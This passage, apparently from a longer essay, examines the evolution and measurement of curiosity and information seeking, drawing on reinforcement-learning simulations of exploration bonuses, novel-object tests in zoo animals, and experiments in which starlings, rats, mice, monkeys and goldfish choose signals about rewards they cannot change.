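Even a limited learner can explore without a bonus for novelty. In the boxes experiment, the best reward function based only on food made hunger slightly unpleasant. The learner started with estimates close to zero for every action, so whatever it tried while hungry turned out worse than estimated. It then moved on to actions it hadn't tried, which could look like curiosity to an observer.

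In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose among three simulated slot machines with different odds, and rewarded it only for winning. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge of the odds, the model scored 0.70 when it played the same machines for 30 rounds on average. Its score fell to 0.04 when it played them for only one round on average, and to about zero when it could remember only the last few events. In a small maze, cutting its memory to a quarter reduced its score from 0.67 to 0.12. Ignoring rewards from later rounds made little difference with the slot machines but reduced the maze score to 0.41.

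Here exploration was purely a means to winning. But the training data came from random play, so the model didn't have to explore to get experience while it was learning how to explore. A young animal has no such supply of data. Selection over many generations might still have given some animals a good strategy for exploring without making information rewarding to them.

### When a bonus helps and when it harms

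In more recent simulations, exploration bonuses helped some networks and hurt others. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, had artificial neural networks look for an invisible path across a grid. A network that stepped off the path went back to the start, so it had to remember its mistakes. A novelty bonus raised the success rate of one network with a good memory from 17 to 63 per cent, but lowered that of a network with no memory from 6 per cent to zero.

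Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a small penalty for each step off the path. As with the short-sighted forager, the immediate penalty was enough to make exploring unrewarding, so without a bonus every network's success rate fell to zero. With a bonus, the two best networks still succeeded more than half the time. But when the task rewarded each step of progress along the path, the same bonus often hindered the networks, and it reduced one network's success rate from 75 to 61 per cent.

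*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used artificial evolution to set how much learners valued novelty, causing changes and getting close to a goal at each stage of training. Novelty always had the largest weight at the start. On a task that learners found hard with the task reward alone, the best evolved schedule raised the average score from 0.67 to 0.74. On an easier task, learners scored 0.87 with the task reward alone, but only 0.27 with two of the four evolved schedules. The small gain on the hard task is weak evidence, because there were only ten runs per condition and no significance tests. The drop on the easier task is much larger, and it fits the idea that a bonus is least useful where ordinary rewards already guide learning.

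None of these learners could die. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, added fatal lava and slippery ice to a grid. Learners rewarded for gaining information discovered the most squares but often died, because they kept trying to predict where they would slide on the ice and ended up in the lava. Learners rewarded for controlling their next position avoided death by staying where they started. Adding the two rewards together produced the most discoveries per death. But a learner that died could start again with what it had learned. An animal can't, so selection should be harsher than this simulation on a pure information seeker, and also on an animal that never leaves home, since it would starve. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes testing whether scarce resources would make such comfortable habits unsustainable.

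The ice held these learners much as a screen of random noise holds a learner that seeks surprise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that a learner can go wrong in this way even if it maximises its reward perfectly. They imagine a machine with an alarm that might ring one day. When the machine starts, the learner can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits and colours, generated by a rule the learner already knows. A reward for surprise favours the display, and so does a reward for rarely seen observations, if the learner plays for long enough.

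A learner might also satisfy a drive too easily. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), learners with an artificial need that they could relieve themselves did so and left their task unsolved. They did worse than learners without the need until relieving it came with a modest drawback. Wild animals nearly always face some drawback when they go to look at something new.

### Which animals should be curious

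The commenter on Soares's essay listed a long enough life among the conditions for curiosity to be useful. More precisely, its usefulness depends on how many times the information will help in the future. A long-lived animal that is about to migrate gains little from exploring its local patch, and an old animal gains less than a young one. Danger works against curiosity and can reverse the effect of a long life. Long-lived species should therefore be among the most curious if they have few predators, and among the least curious if new things are often deadly to them.

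The commenter's condition that surroundings should be unpredictable but not chaotic also fits the patch example. If good patches ran dry after four days, trying a new one would at best break even. Some variation, like the movement on the ice, is impossible to learn. Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that could not tell where it was inside a dark room. The best reward function included a small reward for rarely tried actions and a strong penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing, so the bird learned to go around the room. People may have a similar safeguard, since *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites evidence that human curiosity follows learning progress more than uncertainty.

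An animal gains nothing from information it forgets. If the forager has a 50% chance of remembering what it found, the average gain from trying a safe patch falls from 1 unit a day to 0.5, and the forager needs more than 7 days, rather than 4, for the trial to be worthwhile. But memory can also reduce the need for a bonus, as it did for the bird that kept track of the corridors, so the prediction that animals with better memories will be more curious is less certain than the one about danger. It is most plausible for animals that remember well but plan poorly.

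Hunger complicates any test of these predictions. If the old patch yielded only 1 unit a day, even the short-sighted forager would try the new one, since 2 is more than 1. It would need no bonus to explore, so its exploring would not be evidence of curiosity. The bonus makes a difference when an animal is doing well enough to stay where it is. A drive that evolved for such cases may also operate where it brings no benefit. A foraging model of starling choice offers a similar explanation for why starlings give up food for information they cannot use.

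## Measuring curiosity in animals that cannot report it

Researchers can't ask a crocodile why it bit a chain, so they have to infer its motive from its behavior. They usually use the novel-object test, in which they put something unfamiliar near an animal and record how it reacts. Hunger and other factors can make an animal look more or less curious than it is.

### A novel-object test from start to finish

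A careful test begins with a baseline. When the object will be placed beside food, researchers first time how long the animal takes to start eating with nothing new in sight. Suppose one bird normally starts eating after 10 seconds and another after 5 minutes, and a plastic toy beside the dish delays each by a minute. The second bird takes about five times as long as the first to start eating beside the toy, but the toy delays both equally.

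Researchers then put the object beside food or somewhere on its own. They record the latency (the time before the animal approaches or touches the object) and the total time the animal spends in contact with it. Some also list the different things the animal does with the object. If the animal's interest fades during a test or over repeated tests, it is habituating.

An early example is Glickman and van Laer's *The Development of Curiosity Within the Genus Panthera* (1964), a study of lions, tigers, leopards and jaguars in two American zoos. Each cat received wooden blocks, chains, wooden rods, rubber tubing and crumpled paper in turn. Each set of objects stayed in the cage for six minutes, which Glickman and van Laer divided into 72 five-second periods. A cat scored a point for every period in which it turned towards the objects or touched them, but not if it bumped into them while walking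 about.

Average scores rose from 5.8 at four to six weeks of age to 66.0 at 15 to 24 weeks, and were 22.8 in adults. All six adults responded less in the last minute than in the first, while the cubs showed no clear habituation. Curiosity is probably not the only cause of the age differences. Half of the youngest cubs fell asleep during at least one test, and few of them chewed anything, so drowsiness and poor coordination probably contributed to their low scores. The adults' scores also varied greatly by object. On their first test they scored 45.3 for blocks and 1.8 for paper, so a researcher who used only paper would have found almost no curiosity in adult cats.

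### Other reasons to approach or stay away

Fear can delay exploration even when an animal is interested. GlobalSpec's *Watch a Parrot Use a Touchscreen* describes an experiment with parrots and crows in which the more neophobic birds explored new shapes as much as the others but started much later. A short test would have made them look incurious. Hunger can make an animal look more curious than it is if the object is near food, because the animal may approach only to eat. A bored animal may handle anything that relieves the monotony, and a restless one will come across the object more often just by moving around.

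The object may also resemble something the animal eats or fears. Glickman and van Laer's cats chewed, swatted and kicked the objects much as cats treat prey, although all had grown up in zoos. A leopard that bites a rubber tube may be practising a kill rather than finding out what the tube is. An object designed to look striking may not much interest an animal that relies on smell.

The presence of people can also affect the results. They may frighten a wild animal, while a zoo animal may associate them with food. Forss and colleagues found that habituation to humans raised curiosity in vervet monkeys. The animals that complete a test may also not be typical of their species. Glickman and van Laer dropped two cubs from their study that became too disturbed. Many laboratories let animals decide whether to take part, which is kinder but may leave them with the boldest or hungriest animals.

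Fear can mask interest, so neophobia (fear of new things) and neophilia (attraction to them) need separate measures. One monkey might walk up to a new object after a minute, touch it once and leave, while another might watch from a distance for an hour and then spend the afternoon taking it apart. Judged only by how quickly they approached, the first monkey would seem more curious, even though the second explored the object for much longer.

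A novel-object test that includes food mostly measures neophobia, since the animal has a reason to approach whether or not the object interests it. Without food, an animal that approaches is probably attracted to the object, but one that stays away could be frightened or indifferent. *Novelty at second glance*, a statistical analysis of many such studies, reports that researchers usually call the trait neophobia when there is food, and boldness, exploration or neophilia when there isn't. It also reports that the tests reliably distinguish individuals, but results differ greatly between studies of the same species.

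Wariness of new objects does not necessarily go with wariness of new places, either. In one experiment, house sparrows' reactions to new objects did not correlate with how readily they entered an unfamiliar space. The space contained nothing attractive, so the experiment may have measured neophilia (attraction to novelty) rather than wariness. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) followed up on this problem in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* and again found no correlation.

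### Two surveys of zoo animals

All of this makes it hard to rank species by curiosity. In the 1966 zoo survey that Nagel describes, Glickman and Richard Sroges tested more than 200 animals from over 100 species with the same kinds of objects. Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith (1997), in *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment*, summarise the differences as broadly related to ecology, with carnivores and primates investigating more than herbivores. That pattern fits the selection claim's prediction about diet, but Nagel's objection that the objects suited some animals better than others still applies.

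Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015) reproduces some of the survey's notes. No kangaroo scored above 6 on anything but the paper. The oldest male began to eat the paper, and the researchers stopped the test after he had chewed steadily for two minutes. A young male chewed it without trying to swallow. The females hardly reacted. The youngest kangaroo grew so upset that it leapt blindly about the stall, and the researchers could not finish the test. So the highest scores may have come from animals that took the paper for food, and at least one kangaroo was too frightened for its score to be a good measure of curiosity.

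In *Curious creatures*, Hall, Melfi and colleagues (2018) gave 44 animals of six species at a zoo in Sydney three objects: an orange block, a striped object that an experimenter moved with a rope, and a mirror. They scaled the block and the striped object to each species' height. Each test lasted 15 minutes and took place before the zoo opened, with the animals in their usual groups. The table shows the number of animals that interacted with each object.

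| Species | Animals tested | Block | Moving object | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbary sheep | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indian star tortoise | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Little penguin | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Red kangaroo | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Red-tailed black cockatoo | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Lemurs look like the most curious species when tested with the block, but penguins do when tested with the mirror. The moving object kept the penguins in the water. The result also depends on what is measured. The cockatoos never touched anything, but they turned towards the moving object after 26 seconds on average and never turned towards the block. Fewer lemurs responded to the mirror than to the block, but the average time per lemur was 59 seconds with the mirror and 7 seconds with the block.

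Part of this difference comes from the scoring. An animal had to touch the block or the moving object for its response to count, but following its own movements in the mirror counted even without contact. An animal may also take its reflection for a stranger, which would make its interest social. Hall and colleagues presented the mirror last to every species, so the animals had already met two odd objects that week. The lemurs and the kangaroos, the only two species that responded to all three objects, were also the only two living in enclosures that visitors walk through. They might approach objects readily as much because they live among people as because of their species.

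Hall and colleagues did not conclude that the sheep and cockatoos lacked curiosity, since the objects may not have appealed to them. The same caution applies to any supposed exception to the requirement claim.

### From new objects to broken ones

At best, a novel-object test shows perceptual curiosity. To show that an animal seeks information for its own sake, researchers need a situation in which it has something specific to find out and nothing else to gain. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) let monkeys choose among three cups, one of which held two pieces of food and the others one each. The monkeys stood up or crouched to look into the cups more often when the cups were opaque. But looking could help a monkey get more food, so this doesn't show that the monkeys wanted the information for its own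 sake.

Völter, Lambert and Huber (2020), in *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?*, suggest checking whether an animal investigates when something contradicts what it knows. Investigating should bring no direct reward, and it may include actions that could reveal the cause.

The best-known attempt is Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii's *Do chimpanzees seek explanations?* (2001). They trained chimpanzees for six months to stand a block upright on a platform in return for food. Five-year-old children learned the same task from a demonstration, spoken instructions and two practice trials. In the first experiment, the researchers substituted sham blocks that could not stand because their ends were slightly bevelled. The chimpanzees explored these about as much as the children did. In the second, the sham blocks looked identical to the originals but had a different centre of gravity. Sixty-one per cent of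 the children inspected the bottom of the block at least once, and two of the 18 asked why it wouldn't stand. The chimpanzees did not examine it.

Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii called their studies preliminary, but suggested that only humans may take an interest in why objects behave as they do. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* points out that a block that can't stand earns no reward, so the reward changed along with the block. A child who turned the block over may have wanted the reward back, which weakens the evidence that the children looked out of curiosity alone. The objection does less to explain the chimpanzees' apparent lack of interest, since they had the same practical reason to look, unless losing the food upset them or made them repeat what had worked before.

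Völter and colleagues suggest other reasons for the chimpanzees' behaviour. After months of training, the chimpanzees may have learned a series of movements rather than a goal, and so blamed their own movements when the block fell. They had also encountered sham blocks in the first experiment, and may have got used to failure. Chimpanzees with a different upbringing might have done better. The experiment may therefore have been a poor test of whether chimpanzees look for explanations, though these possibilities aren't evidence that they do.

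### Parrots with odd balls and dogs with an impossible one

Two other experiments avoided the problem of a missing food reward by using toys. Völter and colleagues describe work in which kakarikis, a kind of parrot, had three days to explore a red ball. On the fourth day the researcher replaced it with one that differed in colour or shape, or that had a ball bearing inside and so moved differently. The birds' exploration increased most when the new ball moved differently. In a second experiment they spent longer with symmetrical objects that were heavier on one side, and with lopsided objects that balanced in the middle.

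The birds may just have liked how some of the objects moved or felt, though a taste for wobbling doesn't fit the second experiment very well, since the attractive objects shared a mismatch between their shape and their balance. Even if the mismatch attracted the birds, they may have enjoyed the surprise without looking for its cause.

In the second experiment, reported in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* (Völter, Tomašić and colleagues, 2023), pet dogs watched a ball move along a small stage, behind one screen and then another. For some dogs, the ball appeared in the gap between the screens, as a ball normally would. For the rest, it disappeared behind the first screen and seemed to come out from behind the second without crossing the gap, because the experimenter had hidden another ball behind the second screen. Each dog then had three minutes with an identical ball and two other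 toys.

Dogs that had seen the impossible event spent an average of 43.9 seconds with the ball, compared with 16.4 seconds for the others. The difference was statistically significant when time with the ball was measured as a share of the three minutes, but narrowly missed significance when it was measured as a share of the time spent with any toy. Völter and colleagues analysed 63 dogs and left out eight that approached nothing, so the averages describe only dogs that explored at least one toy.

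The impossible event may have just drawn more attention to the ball, and this attention may have carried over to the play session. Völter and colleagues reply that the surprised dogs should then have gone to the ball first more often than the other dogs did, but the surprised dogs did not. However, dogs that wanted to know how the ball had vanished might also be expected to go to it first more often. The experiment shows that surprise can lead dogs to explore, and leaves open whether they were trying to find anything out.

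### A broken mechanism that still paid out

Völter, Lambert and Huber proposed a different kind of test, in which a food dispenser changes how it works but the animal still gets its food. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* reports such a test with 17 adult kea, a parrot species known for its play and curiosity, and 31 three-year-old children.

The kea worked with a transparent box. When a bird pushed a wooden tool into the right-hand side, an arm slid out from under a tray on the left, and a peanut fell to the ground. The researcher could secretly remove a small part from the arm's hinge, which split the arm in two so that the push no longer moved the tray. The researcher then lifted the lid and put the peanut on the ground by hand. When the box worked, the researcher went through the motions of removing the part and placing the peanut. A cardboard sheet covered the front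 of the right-hand compartment, but a bird had 30 seconds after getting the peanut to peek in from the side and see the mechanism.

Each bird had eight sessions, each with one trial in which the box worked and one in which it didn't, in varying order. Fifteen of the 17 birds peeked at least once, but they peeked about as often, and for about as long, whether or not the box worked. The experiment had a 66 to 74 per cent chance, calculated beforehand, of detecting an effect of the expected size, so it could have missed a real one.

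The children used a similar box that released a sticker in a plastic ball. Fifteen of the 31 (48 per cent) peeked at least once. They peeked more after the box had failed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The main measure the researchers had specified in advance was whether a child peeked in a given trial, and its p-value was 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05. If the failure had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. The share of time spent peeking, also specified in advance, showed no clear difference.

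Two further analyses did fall below the limit. Children peeked more times after a failure (p = 0.036), and they were also more likely to peek after one while the researcher was out of the room (p = 0.035). But these analyses were exploratory, and testing several measures will sometimes produce such a result by chance. Nine children communicated with the researcher, all for the first time after a failure, which supports the idea that they noticed something was wrong, though only two of them asked why.

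The children and the kea were tested differently, which could have affected the results. The children heard an explanation of the box, could remove the tool after inserting it, and received a reward other than food. They had four working trials followed by four broken ones, all in one session. The researcher stayed with the kea but left the children after about nine seconds, although a parent or teacher remained nearby. Some children may have felt freer to investigate without an unfamiliar adult watching. Because the broken trials always came last, the children had also had more time to get used to the situation. That probably doesn't explain their extra peeking, since they tended to peek less as the trials went on.

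The kea also had more chances to peek than the children, 16 rather than 8, so the 88 and 48 per cent don't show that kea are nearly twice as curious. If every child had the same chance of peeking in every trial, 16 trials would have raised the children's figure from 48 to about 73 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the children showed epistemic curiosity in this setting and the kea did not. One possible reason is that kea enjoy peeking for its own sake. In an earlier experiment, kea that had to find food in one of two tubes kept looking into both ends of both tubes even after they had seen where the food was. Another possible reason is that the kea did not understand the mechanism or did not find the failure odd. If a desire for experience counts as curiosity, the kea may well have been curious every time they looked, but the result is no evidence that they wanted to know why the box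 had failed.

### What a convincing test must hold constant

The reward and the subject's history of reward have to be the same whether or not something surprising happens. In *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays*, the researchers put worms on a fruit hanging from a string to help some birds overcome their fear of new things. Those birds later looked longer at certain pictures that included a string, probably because they expected worms. The surprising object should also look, sound and smell like the ordinary one, and people should behave the same way around both. Subjects need equal practice and equal opportunities to investigate, and the surprising trials should be spread among the others. If the test compares species, each should learn the task in the same way, as far as possible without words.

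Even a test that met all these conditions could miss an animal's curiosity if the animal never noticed the surprise. In *Physio-behavioural manifestations of 'surprise' in two parrot species*, Smith, Folkertsma and colleagues (2025) secretly swapped pieces of food. Kea were more likely to explore after a swap, but Goffin's cockatoos were not. Kea did this even when the new food was better than the food they had seen, according to Scimex's *Kea show stronger surprise responses than cockatoos*. They may have been looking for the missing piece, though, so their exploration shows that they noticed the swap but doesn't show that they wanted an explanation.

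In *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)*, Smith, Lambert and Seed (2026) found no such effect in 19 capuchins. The monkeys dug through wood shavings in every trial, and for about as long whether or not the food had changed. Yet 15 of them had taken part in an earlier experiment, with a larger box and nothing to dig in, where capuchins did search more after a swap. The researchers dropped the food into a tower of one colour for swaps and a tower of another colour when the food stayed the same. Before and after these trials, they let the monkeys explore a separate pair of towers, one in each colour. General excitement should make an animal explore both towers, so this is a good way to separate it from curiosity about a particular surprise. The monkeys did not favour the swap colour more after the trials than before.

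When animals investigate in nearly every trial, as these monkeys did, a surprise can't make them investigate much more. The kea researchers suggest making it harder to peek. A kea that merely likes looking into boxes might not bother if it had to work to see inside, so extra effort after a failure would be better evidence that it wanted to know what had gone wrong.

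## Do animals pay for information they cannot use?

The kea gave up almost nothing to peek into the box, so their peeking was poor evidence of how much they valued what they saw. An animal that gives up food or water to find something out provides better evidence, as long as the information is non-instrumental, meaning the animal cannot use it to increase its rewards in the task. Researchers usually offer such information by telling an animal early whether a reward is coming, when it cannot change the outcome.

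Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, trace the method to a 1951 thesis by the psychologist Wyckoff. He gave pigeons a white key to peck. In some periods pecking brought food every 30 seconds, and in others it brought none. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red in good periods and green in bad ones. The pedal had no effect on the food, but the pigeons learned to press it. A pigeon that saw green could stop pecking and rest, so the information wasn't entirely useless. In newer versions of the task, the animal has nothing left to do after choosing.

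### One choice, step by step

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, used one of these newer versions with wild-caught starlings. A trial went like this:

1. After a gap of 25 seconds, a light flashed on a central key, and the bird pecked it.
2. Two side keys lit up white. One was always the informative option and the other the uninformative option. The bird pecked one, and the other went dark.
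3. The chosen key changed colour. On the informative side, one colour meant that food was coming and another meant that it wasn't. On the uninformative side there were also two colours, but neither predicted anything.
4. Ten seconds passed, whatever the bird did.
5. Food arrived or didn't, and the next gap began.

In two-thirds of the trials only one side key lit up, so every bird learned what each side led to.

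The informative key led to food 20 per cent of the time, and the uninformative key 50 per cent. Over 100 choices, a bird would get about 20 meals by always picking the informative key, about 50 by always picking the other, and about 35 by picking at random. The six starlings picked the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time, so they got about 60 per cent less food than they could have.

The birds understood what the colours meant. When the researchers let them choose directly between colours, they chose the one that guaranteed food over the uninformative ones 83 to 89 per cent of the time. They chose the colour that meant no food only about 5 per cent of the time.

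Vasconcelos and colleagues then lowered the informative key's probability of reward further. At 10 per cent, a fifth of the other key's, the starlings' preference had hardly changed. At 5 per cent they still chose the informative key about three-quarters of the time on average, but their choices varied so much that the result did not differ significantly from chance. Some later papers cite this result as a significant preference. The birds clearly switched only when the informative key never gave a reward.

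### From macaques to goldfish

Pigeons give up about as much food for information as starlings do, and will also choose an informative option that provides 80 per cent less than the alternative. Rats are less willing to give up food. When both options provided the same amount, the rats tested by Ajuwon and colleagues chose the informative lever almost every time. Rats in other experiments gave up a fifth of their food for the signal, but in several experiments where the informative option provided less food, rats showed no preference for it.

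Mice are also willing to give up some water for information they cannot use. In an experiment described by Thau (2026) in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*, thirsty mice chose between two ports with the same chance of water. Smells at one port showed whether water was coming, but smells at the other did not. The mice chose the informative port 78 per cent of the time. In an early version of the study, *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) estimated that the information was worth 4 to 6 microlitres of water to a mouse, more than half of what it could expect to drink on a trial. When they moved the information to the opposite port, most mice switched to that port. Four of the 33 mice at first preferred the uninformative port, but they stayed on the same side after the switch, so they probably liked that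 side.

*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes the best-known experiment with monkeys, which had only two subjects. The two rhesus macaques chose between coloured targets by looking at them. Whichever target they chose, they received a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later, with equal probability. One target also produced a shape that showed which drink was coming. One monkey chose that target about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always. Other macaques have accepted less water in return for such signals. People behave similarly. In a computerised card game described in *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020), players paid to see their cards early, although this could not affect what they won.

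Goldfish are the exception so far. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) trained eight goldfish to choose a side of a tank by swimming to it. Both sides gave food half the time, after a five-second delay. On one side, coloured circles on a screen showed whether food was coming. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, and on average they developed no preference for either side. They had learned what the circles meant, though, because they waited near the feeder when the circles signalled food and swam away when they signalled none.

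The wait may have been too short for the fish to prefer information. Bussell and colleagues found that mice became indifferent to information when the wait fell to between one and four seconds, and experiments with starlings, pigeons and rats usually make them wait ten seconds. The sample of eight fish was also small, though experiments with similar numbers of rats and starlings found very strong preferences.

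When Ajuwon and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, no one had tested whether invertebrates choose signals they cannot use, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The researchers suggest testing cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from those of vertebrates about 500 million years ago. If cuttlefish chose such signals, the preference would probably have evolved more than once.

### What the animals might be after

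The simplest explanation is that information is itself a reward, either because finding out is pleasant or because not knowing is unpleasant. If so, the choice shows a drive to know. Animals should want bad news as well as good, and should want information most when the outcome is most uncertain.

Another possibility is that the good-news signal attracts the animals because food follows it, like the light before a meal in Hull's theory. But this alone does not make the informative option better. Suppose both options give food half the time, and a signal's attraction is proportional to the chance of food, so that a guarantee of food is worth 1, a 50 per cent chance 0.5 and a guarantee of nothing 0. The informative option produces signals worth 1 and 0 equally often, which average 0.5, the same as the signal the uninformative option always produces. For the animals to prefer the informative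 option, the guarantee of food has to be more than twice as attractive as the 50 per cent chance, and the guarantee of nothing must not put them off much.

One version of this explanation holds that people enjoy looking forward to a reward once they know it's coming. *The value of what's to come*, a brain-imaging study, identifies activity at the front of the brain that tracks this pleasure during the wait, separately from the expected reward itself. Longer waits leave more time both to enjoy anticipation and to find uncertainty unpleasant, so mice caring more about information when they have to wait longer fits either explanation.

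Ajuwon and colleagues argue that the goldfish are evidence against the good-news explanation, because goldfish can learn to like signals for food and yet did not choose the informative side. But when the researchers offered the circles directly, the fish were indifferent between the one that guaranteed food and those that meant a 50 per cent chance. They chose the one that meant no food only 17 per cent of the time. If the fish valued the circles this way, the informative side should be no more attractive than the other, and probably less. The good-news explanation therefore fits these fish quite well, though it doesn't explain why they valued the circles as they did.

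Animals might also use the signal to prepare. A monkey that knows water is coming could tense its cheeks to enjoy it more, and a rat that knows no food is coming could save its energy. These benefits seem too small to explain why a starling would give up most of its food. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested the idea more directly by adding a second shape that always showed the size of the drink well before it arrived. The monkeys now had time to prepare regardless of which target they chose, but both monkeys still preferred the target that showed the size immediately.

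Preparation is harder to rule out in mice, which nearly always left the informative port after bad news. Bussell and colleagues found no strong correlation between how often a mouse left and how strongly it preferred information. But if nearly all mice left nearly every time, their rates of leaving varied too little to show a correlation clearly.

### When the only news is bad

Removing the signal for food should show whether animals want information or just that signal. Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues divided 24 rats into three groups and let them choose between two levers, one of which was informative. Both levers gave food half the time after ten seconds. For the first group, the informative lever produced one sound before food and a different sound before no food. For the second, it produced only the no-food sound, with silence before food, and for the third, only the food sound. The rats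 that heard only the no-food sound took longer to develop a preference for the informative lever, but by the end they chose it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for the rats that heard both sounds and 98.8 per cent for those that heard only the food sound.

In several older experiments, by contrast, pigeons worked for signals as long as one of them meant food, but they did not keep working for a signal that only ever meant no food. If pigeons wanted their uncertainty resolved whatever the answer, bad news should have kept them working as well as good news did. It is also unclear whether pigeons want information more when the outcome is more uncertain, since one experiment found that they did and another found that they didn't.

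The rats' choices are less decisive evidence, because a rat that learns that a sound means no food can also learn that silence means food, which makes silence the good-news signal. The rats evidently did learn this, since they kept their heads in the food tray for an average of 1.76 of the ten seconds when silence meant food was coming, compared with 0.70 seconds when they heard the no-food sound. Starlings in a similar experiment avoided the informative key at first but over several days came to prefer it, as one would expect if they had to learn what the missing signal meant. So the test is evidence against a general desire for information in pigeons, but it doesn't establish one in rats or starlings.

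The evidence for seeking out bad news is clearer in people than in other animals. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe a game in which players had to decide when to stop taking risks and keep their winnings. Afterwards, players could find out how much more they might have won. The answer was nearly always disappointing and could not help them later, yet some spent effort, time or money to get it, and learning it made them feel worse.

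### A rule made for chasing prey

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the starlings' choices come from a rule that works in the wild. A wild predator can give up when its prey escapes and look for something else, but a starling in the laboratory has to wait out the ten seconds even when it knows it will get nothing.

Suppose that a predator searches for *s* seconds, chases its prey for *t* seconds and catches it with probability *p*, and that eating takes no time. If the predator learns the outcome only at the end of the chase, it gets *p*/(*s* + *t*) meals per second. If it learns the outcome at the start and abandons chases that would fail, it gets *p*/(*s* + *pt*), because it chases only the prey it will catch. The table shows meals per hour for ten-second chases when the predator catches 20 per cent of informative prey and 50 per cent of uninformative prey.

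| Search time | Informative prey, predator must wait | Informative prey, predator can leave | Uninformative prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 | 180 | 150 |
| 10 seconds | 36 | 60 | 90 |
| 25 seconds | 21 | 27 | 51 |

Being able to leave makes the informative prey the better choice only if searching takes less than about 3.3 seconds. To explain the starlings' choices, Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore also assume that birds leave search time out of their estimates because it is the same for both options. Informative prey then yields one meal for every ten seconds of chasing, however often it escapes, while uninformative prey yields one for every twenty. This explains why the starlings hardly reacted when the researchers cut the informative key's chance of food from 20 to 10 per cent.

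Ignoring search time is reasonable if prey turn up one at a time, as Vasconcelos and colleagues think they mostly do in nature. The predator then only has to choose between chasing this prey and searching for another, and a chase is always worth trying if the predator finds out immediately whether the prey will escape. But when two prey turn up together, a wild bird that follows the same rule can end up with less food, as the lower rows of the table show.

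The rule also explains why timing mattered. When the informative key gave its signal only at the end of the ten seconds, the starlings almost always chose the key that gave more food. A signal that late would neither help a predator abandon a chase nor shorten a curious bird's uncertainty, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The starlings that got only the no-food signal fit the rule well, because a predator should leave when it learns that no food is coming. The pigeons that wouldn't work for a no-food signal don't fit it as well, though Wyckoff's kind of task may not be comparable. The original version of the rule also fails to explain why rats stop choosing the signal when they have to give up too much food for it. Goldfish feed mainly by suction and scavenging, so they may rarely face the problem that the rule solves.

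If this explanation is right, selection could have produced a strong preference for informative options without an epistemic drive. A starling could choose them without enjoying finding out, as long as its estimates left out the time it spends waiting once it knows no reward is coming. Similarly, the simulated learners of Singh and colleagues gathered useful information because they liked opening boxes. But the rule mainly describes the purpose the preference serves, and a bird that did enjoy finding out could make the same choices.

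### Neurons that respond to information

The same behaviour could come from different motives, so researchers have looked for differences in the brain. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire when an animal gets more reward than it expected, or a sign that more is coming, and fall briefly silent when it gets less. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 of these neurons in their two macaques. The neurons responded to signs of a large or small drink in the usual way. They also tended to fire when the monkey saw the target that led to information, and to fire less when it saw only the uninformative target, although both led to the same amount of water. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the monkey chose information more often.

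Information and water affect some of the same neurons, so monkeys plausibly learn to seek both in the same way. But this overlap doesn't show that the monkeys wanted the information itself. Dopamine neurons respond to anything that has become a sign of reward, so a target that leads to an attractive good-news signal should excite them too. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiment why the monkeys valued the informative target.

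Neurons that respond to information and not to water would be stronger evidence. Bussell and colleagues recorded 1,138 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, a region involved in judging what things are worth. About 20 per cent of them behaved differently when the mouse expected information, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. These neurons only partly overlapped with those that responded to the prospect of water, which makes it less likely that the mice just overestimated how much water the informative port would give them. But neurons in this region also respond to planned movements, and the mice acted differently at the two ports. They licked the spout immediately at the uninformative port, but at the informative one they waited until they had smelled the odour that indicated whether water was coming.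 Some of the neurons might therefore have reflected when the mouse planned to lick.

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a closer match in macaques, where some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the striatum became active in anticipation of information, almost regardless of how much reward was at stake. If these neurons tracked only the appeal of good news, they should have responded more when the possible reward was larger.

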